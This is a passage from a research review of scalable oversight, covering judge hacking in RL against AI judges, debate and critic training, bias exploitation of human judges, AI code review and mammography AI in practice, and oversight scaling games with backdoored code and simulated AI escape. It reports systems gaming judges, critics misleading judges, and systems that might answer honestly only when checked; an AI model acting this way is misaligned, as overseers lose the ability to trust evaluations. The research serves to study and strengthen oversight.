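Every judge approved more answers after training, but none of the 12 pairings produced a clear improvement in correctness. The smallest judge ended up approving every answer, although only 2% were correct.

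Training on the answer key helps show how much the judges contributed to these results. It raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) but did not measurably improve the smaller model, whose accuracy stayed at about 32%. The smaller model's failure to improve when trained against the judges is therefore little evidence of a problem with them, but its steep declines are evidence of one, since training on the answer key did not cause them.

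Across the 12 pairings, judges with higher initial ranking accuracy, which an experimenter can measure on a fixed set of answers, tended to lose a smaller share of their catch rate (correlation −0.69). But three of the judges in the table began with nearly the same accuracy, between 82.9% and 84.4%, so a fixed test would have rated them as about equally good. Llama 3.1 went on to lose 67% of its catch rate, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 lost 82%, and the larger OLMo 2 lost 85%.

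Wang also asked whether hacking depends on the judge's own quality or on how much more capable it is than the system. The 0.5-billion-parameter model hacked the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge about 3.5 times sooner than the 1.5-billion-parameter model hacked the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, although the judge's advantage over the system was larger in the first pairing. This suggests that the judge's own quality matters more, but Wang could not formally separate the two explanations with 12 pairings. Only one judge was smaller than the system, and it solved the problems about as well as the system did.

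The study also shows that a researcher who measures only the accuracy of randomly sampled answers could miss judge hacking and conclude that training against the judge was improving the models' mathematics. That accuracy rose during training in 11 of 12 pairings. Wang checked two pairings after 50 steps and found that it had risen by 13 and 23 points on the test problems. The accuracy of the models' most likely answers had changed by only 0.4 and 3.5 points, which could be chance. The models had mostly learned to give their preferred answers more consistently.

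These results come from a single-author preprint. The model Claude Opus 5.5 ran the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Each pairing had only two to four runs. The judges also could not reason before answering, and better judges would probably stay reliable for longer.

### Debate as a training method

Debate was originally proposed as a training method, but most trials have used debaters that were not trained to debate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, reported the first success at making judges more accurate by training the debaters. They used questions about short stories and assigned debaters to wrong answers half the time. Their result concerns the judge's verdicts on assigned answers, so it does not show whether debate training improves the answers a system chooses itself.

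A critic is unlikely to help in training if it does not improve the judge's verdicts before training. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic improved the verdicts in some pairs of models, including some where the judge was much weaker than the system. In one of these pairs, the judge solved 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own and the system solved 62.5%. Their later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), adds that the judge needs a minimum level of ability.

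Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tested whether a critic keeps helping during training. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a language model replaces the human raters. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems similar to those in a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve 67% of the test problems. The system started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was a little weaker than the system for most of the training.

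In the debate condition, the same system also learned to criticize its own solutions. The judge read the problem, the solution and the critique, and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If a share r of the votes favored the solution, the solver received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r. The baseline used the same judge without a critic.

In the baseline, the judge's approval kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. One form of manipulation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the system stayed near its peak accuracy.

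Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, only slightly above the baseline's 72.6%, and at 77.3% with training on the answer key. Debate therefore recovered (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45 of the gap between the baseline and training on the answer key. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher than the baseline's, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same question as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy with debate did not collapse after the peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so doesn't know when to stop training.

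Part of this stability may come from weaker training. Kenton and colleagues made each update four times smaller in the debate runs, to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The solver therefore had less opportunity to learn to hack the judge in the same number of steps. A baseline with equally small updates would show how much of the difference is due to the critic.

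Other changes that should have made the judge's task easier did not help. When the judge compared two solutions instead of evaluating one, hacking happened faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell faster. An experimenter might well have recommended both formats after testing them only on existing solutions.

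Testing a system on problems it has never seen does not prevent it from hacking the judge. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, training on the answer key produced a large difference in reward between training and test problems, while training on the judge's verdicts produced a much smaller one. A plausible explanation is that the system can exploit a weakness in the judge on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical technique works only on some.

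### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic rewarded for winning the judge's votes has its own incentive to mislead. In early runs without a limit on critique length, the critic soon won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. But some errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a limit can also discourage valid critiques.

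*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports that a critic can corrupt the judge's verdicts while the system's answers keep improving. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, with an 8-billion-parameter model as judge. In one version of the debate, the solver could reply to the critique, and the critic then had the last word. The proportion of correct answers rose in every condition, more with debate than without a critic, and most when the model trained on the answer key.

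But after the first 50 steps of the longer debate, the judge's agreement with the ground truth dropped sharply because it rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, even when it had found no error. When the judge was the same 30-billion-parameter model as the debaters, the same decline was slower and smaller. That judge's verdicts were nearly perfect at the start, and answers improved about as much without a critic as with one.

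A judge that rejects most correct answers can still be useful in training. Suppose it approves 30% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns six times as much reward on average, so the solver still earns the most by answering correctly. Because the training method compares several answers to the same problem, the difference between the approval rates matters more than their level. Elasky and colleagues make the related point that approving a wrong answer teaches the system that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward. But this judge would be unsuitable for deciding which answers to release, because it would reject 70% of the correct ones.

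Wells and colleagues ran each condition only once and put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline. The task may also explain the difference from the Google DeepMind results. Kenton and colleagues point out that the system in the other study could already solve most of its problems and made good judgments from the start, so it had less mathematics left to learn.

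### Does assistance prevent hacking or delay it?

Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the system hacked the judge very quickly. One critique slowed the hacking, and allowing the solver to reply slowed it further. With the reply, the system almost matched the accuracy it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique. The weak judge's verdicts started worse but deteriorated at about the same rate as the normal judge's.

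Even the normal judge's verdicts slowly deteriorated with a critic, so the critic delayed the deterioration rather than preventing it. The delay lasted until the runs ended, and there is some evidence that it would have continued. When the researchers matched solvers against critics from slightly earlier or later in training, neither side seemed to get better at winning after about 40% of the run. The solver and critic may have stopped discovering new tactics by then, although they might discover more in a longer run or if the system were more capable.

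In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) studied the same question using less compute. Instead of training a system, they had it produce many answers and kept the one the judge rated highest. Producing more answers increases the optimization pressure on the judge. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and several weaker models as judges, on programming, logic and formal mathematics. Where selection led to judge hacking, additional rounds of debate reduced it.

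The two studies conflict on whether the critic has to improve along with the solver. Gould and colleagues found that optimizing both was no better, within the margin of error, than optimizing the solver against a fixed critic. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a fixed critic did no better than no critic. One possible reason for the difference is that selection can find only behavior that the original system already shows occasionally. If one answer in 10,000 uses a particular trick, fewer than 1% of batches of 64 answers will contain it. Training, however, can reinforce a trick each time it works until it becomes common, and a fixed critic never learns to counter it.

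The judge may limit what a better critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key, on solutions from a fixed system. Critics whose reward depended on their own verdict learned to distinguish correct from incorrect solutions reasonably well. Critics who had to convince the judge of the right verdict improved only slowly. The researchers suspect that the judge was either too inconsistent to learn from or too resistant to changing its verdict. If so, a critic may correctly identify a wrong solution and still be unable to get the judge to reject it.

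### Errors that people make systematically

Human judges probably have weaknesses of this kind too. Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist who works on alignment at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can exploit judges' systematic errors by steering the argument toward the judges' blind spots. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* notes that random errors are easier to deal with, because a developer can correct for them by consulting people often enough.

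Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy. They help when jurors make fairly unrelated mistakes, but can reduce accuracy when jurors share a bias. Suppose each of 101 jurors is right only 40% of the time on questions that trigger a common bias. If their mistakes are otherwise independent, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. A trained debater would have a strong incentive to turn ordinary questions into ones that trigger the bias.

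Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much debaters could gain by exploiting cognitive biases. Each of 369 participants read one AI-written debate about a detective story, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit one of four known biases, though both sides still used facts from the same story. The rewriting moved verdicts toward that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), and the estimates were similar for all four biases.

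Only 30% of people correctly identified the rewritten side, but they resisted the manipulation better, choosing that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Speaking order had a larger effect. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so training that always used the same order would favor one role regardless of the truth.

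The 8.6-point effect is probably larger than the average manipulation attempt would produce, because the researchers kept only debates in which the rewriting had changed at least one AI judge's verdict. They also told the models which techniques to use, so the study does not show that models would learn them through training. If models did learn them, both debaters would have the same incentive to use them, and the effects might partly cancel. Liu and colleagues did not test debates in which both sides used them.

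An experimenter can also pay a system to look for the judge's weaknesses. Let E be the judge's score for an output and T the score that a judge without flaws would give. The system's reward is then

E + α(E − T)

Setting α to 0 gives ordinary training, and raising it increases the reward for outputs that the judge overrates. If a system still does good work when α is high, the method of evaluation is probably robust. Researchers have tried this in a word game with simulated judges, each of which had a known flaw. The system needed a larger incentive to exploit the judge when it had to provide specific claims or critiques for the judge to check. This help compensated for judges that overlooked things, but not for judges whose final assessment was biased.

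### Systems that behave differently in training

Kenton and colleagues also tested training that began with a misleading system, by instructing the solver to give wrong answers. In some runs with the weaker judge, they also instructed the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. Accuracy began much lower, but training raised it to nearly the same peak as without the instructions. The solver learned to ignore its instruction, presumably because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes. The critic remained deceptive, which made the judge less accurate, but the solver still improved.

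They describe this as a relatively mild test. Wrong answers usually reduced the solver's reward, so training discouraged the behavior. A system that answered honestly during training and misled people only in regular use would lose no reward, and its approval and correctness curves could look the same as an honest system's. A system that could tell which problems had an answer key might also answer those honestly and exploit the judge on the rest. Experimenters can make that harder by mixing problems with known answers into ordinary work, but only if the system can't tell them apart.

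## Evidence from regular use in software and medicine

Some software companies and hospitals that use AI assistance in their daily work have published what happened. Their records cover conditions that experimenters usually leave out. People review whatever comes in, under deadlines, and get used to the assistant over months. Regular use also reveals failures that nobody had thought to test for. The people judging the assistant may also know the work better than hired graders do. In her talk on OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers found it hard to grade the reviewer's comments on code they had not written and did not maintain.

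Records from regular use usually lack ground truth and a comparison group, and they omit errors that nobody noticed. A company can count the comments its AI reviewer makes and the changes its engineers later undo, but it can't count the bugs that everyone missed. Without that number it can't calculate a catch rate, so it has to judge reliability from indirect signs.

### Automated code review at OpenAI and Anthropic

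Engineers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the shared code. Trębacz and colleagues reported in December 2025 that an automated reviewer read every pull request at OpenAI. By October 2025, it was also handling more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Engineers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and over 80% of the reactions to comments were positive. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system. Those comments led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on pull requests written by people.

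OpenAI also had people grade several versions of the reviewer on recent changes to open-source projects. GPT-5, with default instructions and only the changed lines to read, found many serious problems but raised many false alarms. A specially trained version made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments. Trębacz described these grades as hard to assign.

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a more expensive system that the company runs on nearly every pull request. Several AI agents look for bugs in parallel, check the bugs they find and rank them by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. The share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system reported findings in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines and 31% of those with fewer than 50. Engineers marked less than 1% of the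 findings as incorrect.

In one case, a one-line change to a service looked routine, but the system warned that it would break authentication, the step that checks who a user is. The engineer fixed it before merging and later said they would not have caught it alone. An experimenter planting errors might never have thought of this one. But this is a single success chosen by a company that sells the product, and such examples cannot include bugs that nobody has found.

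### When an author acts on a comment

An author's code change after a comment does not confirm that the comment was right. She may make a harmless change because it is quicker than arguing, especially since Codex often helps make it. She may also trust the reviewer too much. Conversely, she may ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor or she plans to fix it later.

The share of comments acted on therefore says little about how many are correct. If a share x of comments is correct, and authors act on a share a of the correct ones and b of the wrong ones, they act on

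xa + (1 − x)b

of all comments. OpenAI's figure of 52.7% fits very different reviewers:

| Authors act on correct comments | Authors act on wrong comments | Share of comments that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 95% |
| 90% | 10% | 53% |
| 60% | 50% | 27% |

To estimate b, a company could insert a few false comments, count how many authors act on them, and tell the authors before they merge anything.

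Anthropic's figure of less than 1% is the share of findings that engineers marked as incorrect. The share that is actually incorrect could be much higher, because an engineer who disagrees with a finding may just ignore it. Neither company's figure is a false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound pull requests that receive an unjustified objection.

Trębacz and colleagues also use the comments to watch for a more serious problem. Codex both writes and reviews code, so it might learn to write code that its own reviews do not flag. They acknowledge that they have no clean way to measure this. They conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on Codex's code because developers act on comments about it nearly as often as on comments about people's code. But the reviewer doesn't comment on bugs it misses, so developers could keep acting on the same share of comments even if Codex began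 to write more of those bugs. A better test would be to plant many kinds of bugs in Codex's code and measure what share the reviewer catches.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) does give a figure based on known errors, the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. It estimates that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of these bugs before they reached users. All of them had passed the checks of the time, so this would have been an improvement, though about two thirds would still have got through. The estimate leaves out bugs that never caused a visible incident, and Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms the review would have raised. Engineers also might not have acted on every correct warning.

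### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to code review when AI greatly increases the amount of code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI coding tools. The researchers, who did not work for the company, analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

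Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably does not account for all of this increase. He and colleagues estimated a 1.46-fold increase when they compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same months. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so even this estimate is uncertain.

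The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore handled about twice as many, and the company increasingly relied on automated review.

| Share of pull requests with | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

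The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes.

The usual signs of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that engineers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat. The share that undid an earlier change declined slightly.

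The optimistic reading of the revert rate is that automated review replaced part of human review without letting more bad code through. But engineers can only revert a change after someone notices a problem, and people were now reading less of the code. Suppose that at first 4% of changes have a serious defect and engineers notice and revert half of them. Later, 6% are defective and engineers revert only a third. The revert rate is the same, but the number of defects left in the code is about six times as large:

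| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| Defective changes | 40 | 186 |
| Changes reverted | 20 | 62 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Defective changes left in the code | 20 | 124 |

These numbers are invented, and other evidence from the company is mixed. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse but that they can't rule out slower damage, and I think the data support no stronger conclusion.

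Engineers could decide between the two readings by closely inspecting a random sample of merged changes from before and after the shift, without knowing which period each came from. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes two other proposals. In one, a company looks back at its known defects and records how much human and automated review each had received and how long it took to find. This method misses defects that nobody has found. In the other, the company directs an AI to sabotage an experiment and checks whether its existing oversight catches the sabotage. This is a planted-error experiment under real working conditions, so it would also measure how attentive reviewers are on an ordinary day.

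Human review seems to be declining elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people write with AI in open-source projects close without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members. *Comprehension Audits* found that people in leading open-source AI projects write fewer review comments per line as the amount of code grows.

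### Whether laboratories use scalable oversight in production

*Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) also states that there is no documented case of a frontier AI laboratory using scalable-oversight protocols in production. Whether this is correct depends on what counts as such a protocol. Trębacz introduced OpenAI's code reviewer as "scalable oversight in practice" nearly a year earlier. In both OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts, an AI reports possible flaws and a person decides what to do about them. This is assisted evaluation on real work and a direct successor to CriticGPT.

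The statement is easier to defend if it refers to more elaborate methods such as debate. Neither company's code review reports describe a debate between advisers, and Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment. The reports also don't show that the method works once the AI is more capable than its supervisors.

Evaluation also counts as assisted only if a person does some of it. The paper quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of pull requests eventually received no human review. If one model writes the code, a second reviews it and no person reads the code or the review, the company is relying on the second model's verdict alone. Experiments on assisted people don't show how reliable that process is.

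### Early computer-aided mammography

Radiologists have used software to help them read mammograms since the late 1990s, so medicine has a much longer record than software engineering. In breast screening, a radiologist looks at X-ray images of women without symptoms and decides whom to recall for more tests. Doctors call the catch rate sensitivity, which is the share of women with cancer who are recalled. The false-alarm rate is the share of women without cancer who are recalled, and specificity is 100% minus that rate. The ground truth is whether a woman is diagnosed with cancer within the next year or two.

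The first products, called computer-aided detection, marked suspicious places on the image. Early studies were favorable. *Screening Mammography with Computer-aided Detection* (Freer and Ulissey, 2001) tested the software at a community clinic. Radiologists read 12,860 mammograms without the marks and then immediately looked again at the marked places. The second look raised the number of cancers found from 41 to 49 and the recall rate from 6.5% to 7.7%.

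This design measures what the marks add to a reading the same radiologist has just finished. It doesn't show how carefully she would do the first reading if she always had the software, or whether a second look without marks would have found some of the same cancers.

Later researchers compared facilities and radiologists in ordinary practice. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) analyzed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three US states. Seven facilities adopted computer-aided detection software during the study. Their radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before adopting it and 4.20 after, a difference well within chance. Specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, so they recalled about 30 more of every 1,000 women without cancer. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but this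 could also be due to chance.

Radiologists at facilities that had just adopted the software might have needed time to learn how to use it. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) covers a later period, 2003 to 2009, when the software was common. It compares about 496,000 mammograms that radiologists read with the software to about 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was nearly identical.

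Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without the software, sensitivity was significantly lower with it. They may have relied on it too much and paid less attention to places it had not marked. The study was not randomized, so differences between the women or the clinics could also have contributed. But together, the two studies show no sign of the benefit expected from the first trial, even though radiologists had used the software for years.

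### The MASAI trial

Newer systems use deep learning, in which a program learns from large numbers of images. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each mammogram's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also supported the radiologists' decisions. The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI support than under the standard procedure.

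*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarizes three analyses of cancer screening with and without AI. The first, of about 80,000 women, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In the full group, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29% (95% interval 9% to 51%).

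More detections don't necessarily mean fewer missed cancers. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening met the trial's standard for being no worse than two readers, but the 12% reduction could easily be chance.

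The table compares the two large studies of the older software with MASAI. In each pair, the figure without software comes first.

| | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Seven facilities before and after adoption | 4.15 → 4.20 | 80.4% → 84.0% | 90.2% → 87.2% |
| Lehman and colleagues | Mammograms read without and with software | 4.1 → 4.1 | 87.3% → 85.3% | 91.4% → 91.6% |
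| MASAI | Random assignment | 5.0 → 6.4 | 73.8% → 80.5% | 98.5% → 98.5% |

The sensitivity figures are comparable only within a row, because MASAI followed women for longer and so counted more of the missed cancers.

MASAI's statistically significant increase in sensitivity comes mostly from the additional detections. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards as interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Some of the remaining difference, roughly 1.2 per 1,000, may be due to chance. The rest were cancers still undiscovered in the women whose mammograms two radiologists had read.

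The value of the AI depends on what those hidden cancers would have done. If they were dangerous, the standard procedure missed more than its figures suggest. The total to be found would be closer to the AI group's 7.95 per 1,000, so the standard procedure's sensitivity would be about 5.0 / 7.95 = 63% instead of 73.8%. If they would never have caused symptoms, finding them exposed women to treatment without any benefit. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure deaths from breast cancer or overdiagnosis, which is the detection of such harmless cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 compared with 48), which is encouraging, but these differences in counts are small.

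The trial also can't separate the AI's effect on radiologists from its effect on the workflow, because the AI both chose how many radiologists would read each image and advised them. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, which kept these effects apart. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, so it could not influence their initial judgments. If the AI's score was above a threshold, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had selected it.

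Results from one program may not carry over to another. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies from 2015 to 2025, notes that only one randomized trial, in one country and with one AI system, had shown an increase in detection. Audits that compared programs before and after they introduced AI reported larger gains than the trial, but the review advises caution about them. A European Cancer Prevention Organization panel cites two other non-randomized studies with smaller gains of 17% and 18%. Without random assignment, it is hard to know how much of this variation comes from the AI.

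### How far the comparison with mammography goes

The older software shows how a promising trial can mislead people about regular use. Freer and Ulissey's radiologists had to finish a reading before they saw the software's marks, while a radiologist on an ordinary day could rely on the marks from the start. A trial of AI code review could mislead in the same way if engineers read the code carefully during the study but later only check the AI's comments. Sánchez cites experiments in which people read medical images much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so better software has not removed the risk of over-reliance.

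Long use may also weaken the skills people need when the assistant fails. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After doctors had used AI routinely, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed. An experiment lasting an afternoon couldn't have detected such an effect.

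In both fields, ground truth arrives late, which can distort measurements of progress. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of the AI system used in MASAI on past mammograms from Norway. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed or which had not yet been visible, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A developer who tested only on cancers detected by screening would have seen clear progress and missed the lack of progress on interval cancers. OpenAI's tests on bugs that engineers have already identified have the same limitation.

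The comparison is weaker in other ways. Cancer registries eventually record most of the dangerous tumors that radiologists miss, whereas a security hole can go undiscovered for years. Screening is also a narrow task that hardly changes from one woman to the next. AI assistance has done less well on a more open-ended task. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which physicians diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. Judging an AI's research proposal is probably more like diagnosing these cases than looking for a tumor.

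The most important difference is that training a coding system on a reviewer's verdicts can make the errors she overlooks more common, as the experiments with judge hacking showed. A radiologist who overlooks a certain kind of tumor does not make such tumors more common. A MASAI-style trial of code review could therefore give a good estimate of how well reviewers catch the current model's errors and still be a poor guide to how well they will catch the next model's. The developer would have to repeat the trial after each round of training.

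### Clinician review of AI coaching conversations

*Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US company Grow Therapy uses AI to help clinicians oversee an AI coach that clients use between therapy sessions. The coach held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, too many for clinicians to read. A second model checks each conversation for signs of danger and can pause it, and another scores its quality. Clinicians then review mainly the conversations with low scores or safety alerts, along with a random sample of the rest.

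The clinicians found problems that the automated checks alone had not resolved. The safety system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services, and the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. The company traced the coach's tendency partly to how much of the earlier conversation the model could see, and reduced that amount. Scult and colleagues report that both changes helped, but give no figures.

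Their main result is that clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in conversations the AI had flagged as in those it had not. This means the scores contain useful information, but the catch rate also depends on how many conversations the AI flags. If it flags a share s, its catch rate is

4s / (4s + 1 − s)

An AI that flags 5% of conversations would catch 17% of the poor ones, and one that flags 30% would catch 63%. Scult and colleagues do not report the share of conversations the AI flagged or the number that clinicians reviewed. If the clinicians knew which conversations the AI had flagged, they may also have been more likely to find fault with them. Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, and a fourth advises it. Clinicians already review a random sample of unflagged conversations, so the catch rate could be estimated if the company published the share it flags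 and the number of poor conversations clinicians found in each group.

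## From tested tasks to tasks nobody can check

In medicine, the correct verdict often becomes known eventually. But someone may have to act before the correct verdict is known on a strategy for controlling AI systems that do not exist yet, or on a research result that no expert fully understands. A developer who relies on AI-assisted verdicts in such cases has to infer that a method that worked on tasks with known answers will also work on these.

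The inference has four premises. The uncheckable tasks must resemble the tested ones in whatever makes outputs easy or hard to judge. Their outputs must contain similar errors. The assistant must behave the same way in both settings, even if it can tell them apart. And the gap in skill between the evaluator and the system must be no larger than in the tests.

There are reasons to doubt all four. Many tasks have known answers because something short, such as a quotation or a calculation, settles them, and this also makes an assistant's help easy to verify. Trials therefore probably favor tasks on which assistance works unusually well. Errors can differ too. For example, AI reviewers of hardware designs missed natural bugs about three times as often as planted ones. Judge hacking shows that a system's behavior can change once a developer trains it on the evaluator's verdicts. In a sandwiching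 trial, experts can still outperform the model, but they no longer can on the tasks that matter most here.

An experimenter can partly test the inference on tasks with known answers. She could measure assisted reviewers' accuracy on school and competition mathematics, use it to predict their accuracy on research-level proofs, and then test the prediction on proofs that a computer has checked. If the prediction were wrong, that would be a strong warning against extrapolating further. An accurate prediction would be encouraging, but it would not test the step from the hardest checkable tasks to uncheckable ones.

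### What a run of successes can guarantee

Even if all four premises hold, a trial can only rule out failure rates above a certain level. Suppose an assisted reviewer judges n independent cases without a single failure. If her true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. So 300 cases without a failure support the claim that she fails less than 1% of the time. To support a claim of less than 1 in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 cases without a failure, which would take 10,000 hours at 20 minutes each. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so she would then need about 470 cases to support the 1% claim.

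The cases also have to be independent. If an experimenter makes ten variants of each of 30 problems, and the reviewer always gets all the variants of a problem right or all of them wrong, the 300 cases count as only 30, and the upper bound is about 10%.

Most importantly, the bound applies only to cases drawn the same way as the trial cases. Suppose 5% of real tasks are of a kind that the trial did not include, and the reviewer fails on all of them. Her real failure rate is then at least 5%, even if she passed 30,000 test cases. More cases of the old kinds would not reveal the problem. Some methods avoid assumptions about which cases will come up. The method in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) makes an AI agent more cautious after each bad outcome, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near a chosen target, but someone has to observe after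 every action whether the outcome was bad.

### Measuring how oversight changes with the skill gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the assumption about the skill gap with a measurement. They studied how an overseer's success changes with its own capabilities and those of the system it oversees, to make it possible to estimate that success for untested gaps.

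They used 14 language models in four games. In each game, an overseer called the Guard faces an opponent called Houdini, who tries to defeat the oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers talk and vote to find the one player who is secretly eliminating them.
- In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters.
- In Backdoor Code, Houdini changes a program so that it passes its usual tests but gives a wrong result on one secret input. The Guard has to flag the program as suspicious.
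- In Wargames, an AI at a fictional company tries to escape, and a monitor tries to stop it. A third model narrates five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If the Guard's score is G and Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard whose score equals the Houdini's wins 50% of the time, and a Guard who is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. In every game, each model received one score as a Guard and another as a Houdini. The researchers measured general capability using scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers.

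The researchers expected a model's score in a game to stay flat until the model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally flatten when it played perfectly. All three phases appeared in a simple counting game. In the main games, they fitted whichever parts of this curve the data supported. More capable models were better Guards in Debate and Wargames but hardly better Houdinis. In Mafia, they were better at both roles, but improved faster as Guards. The most worrying pattern was in Backdoor Code, where greater general capability helped Houdinis much more than Guards.

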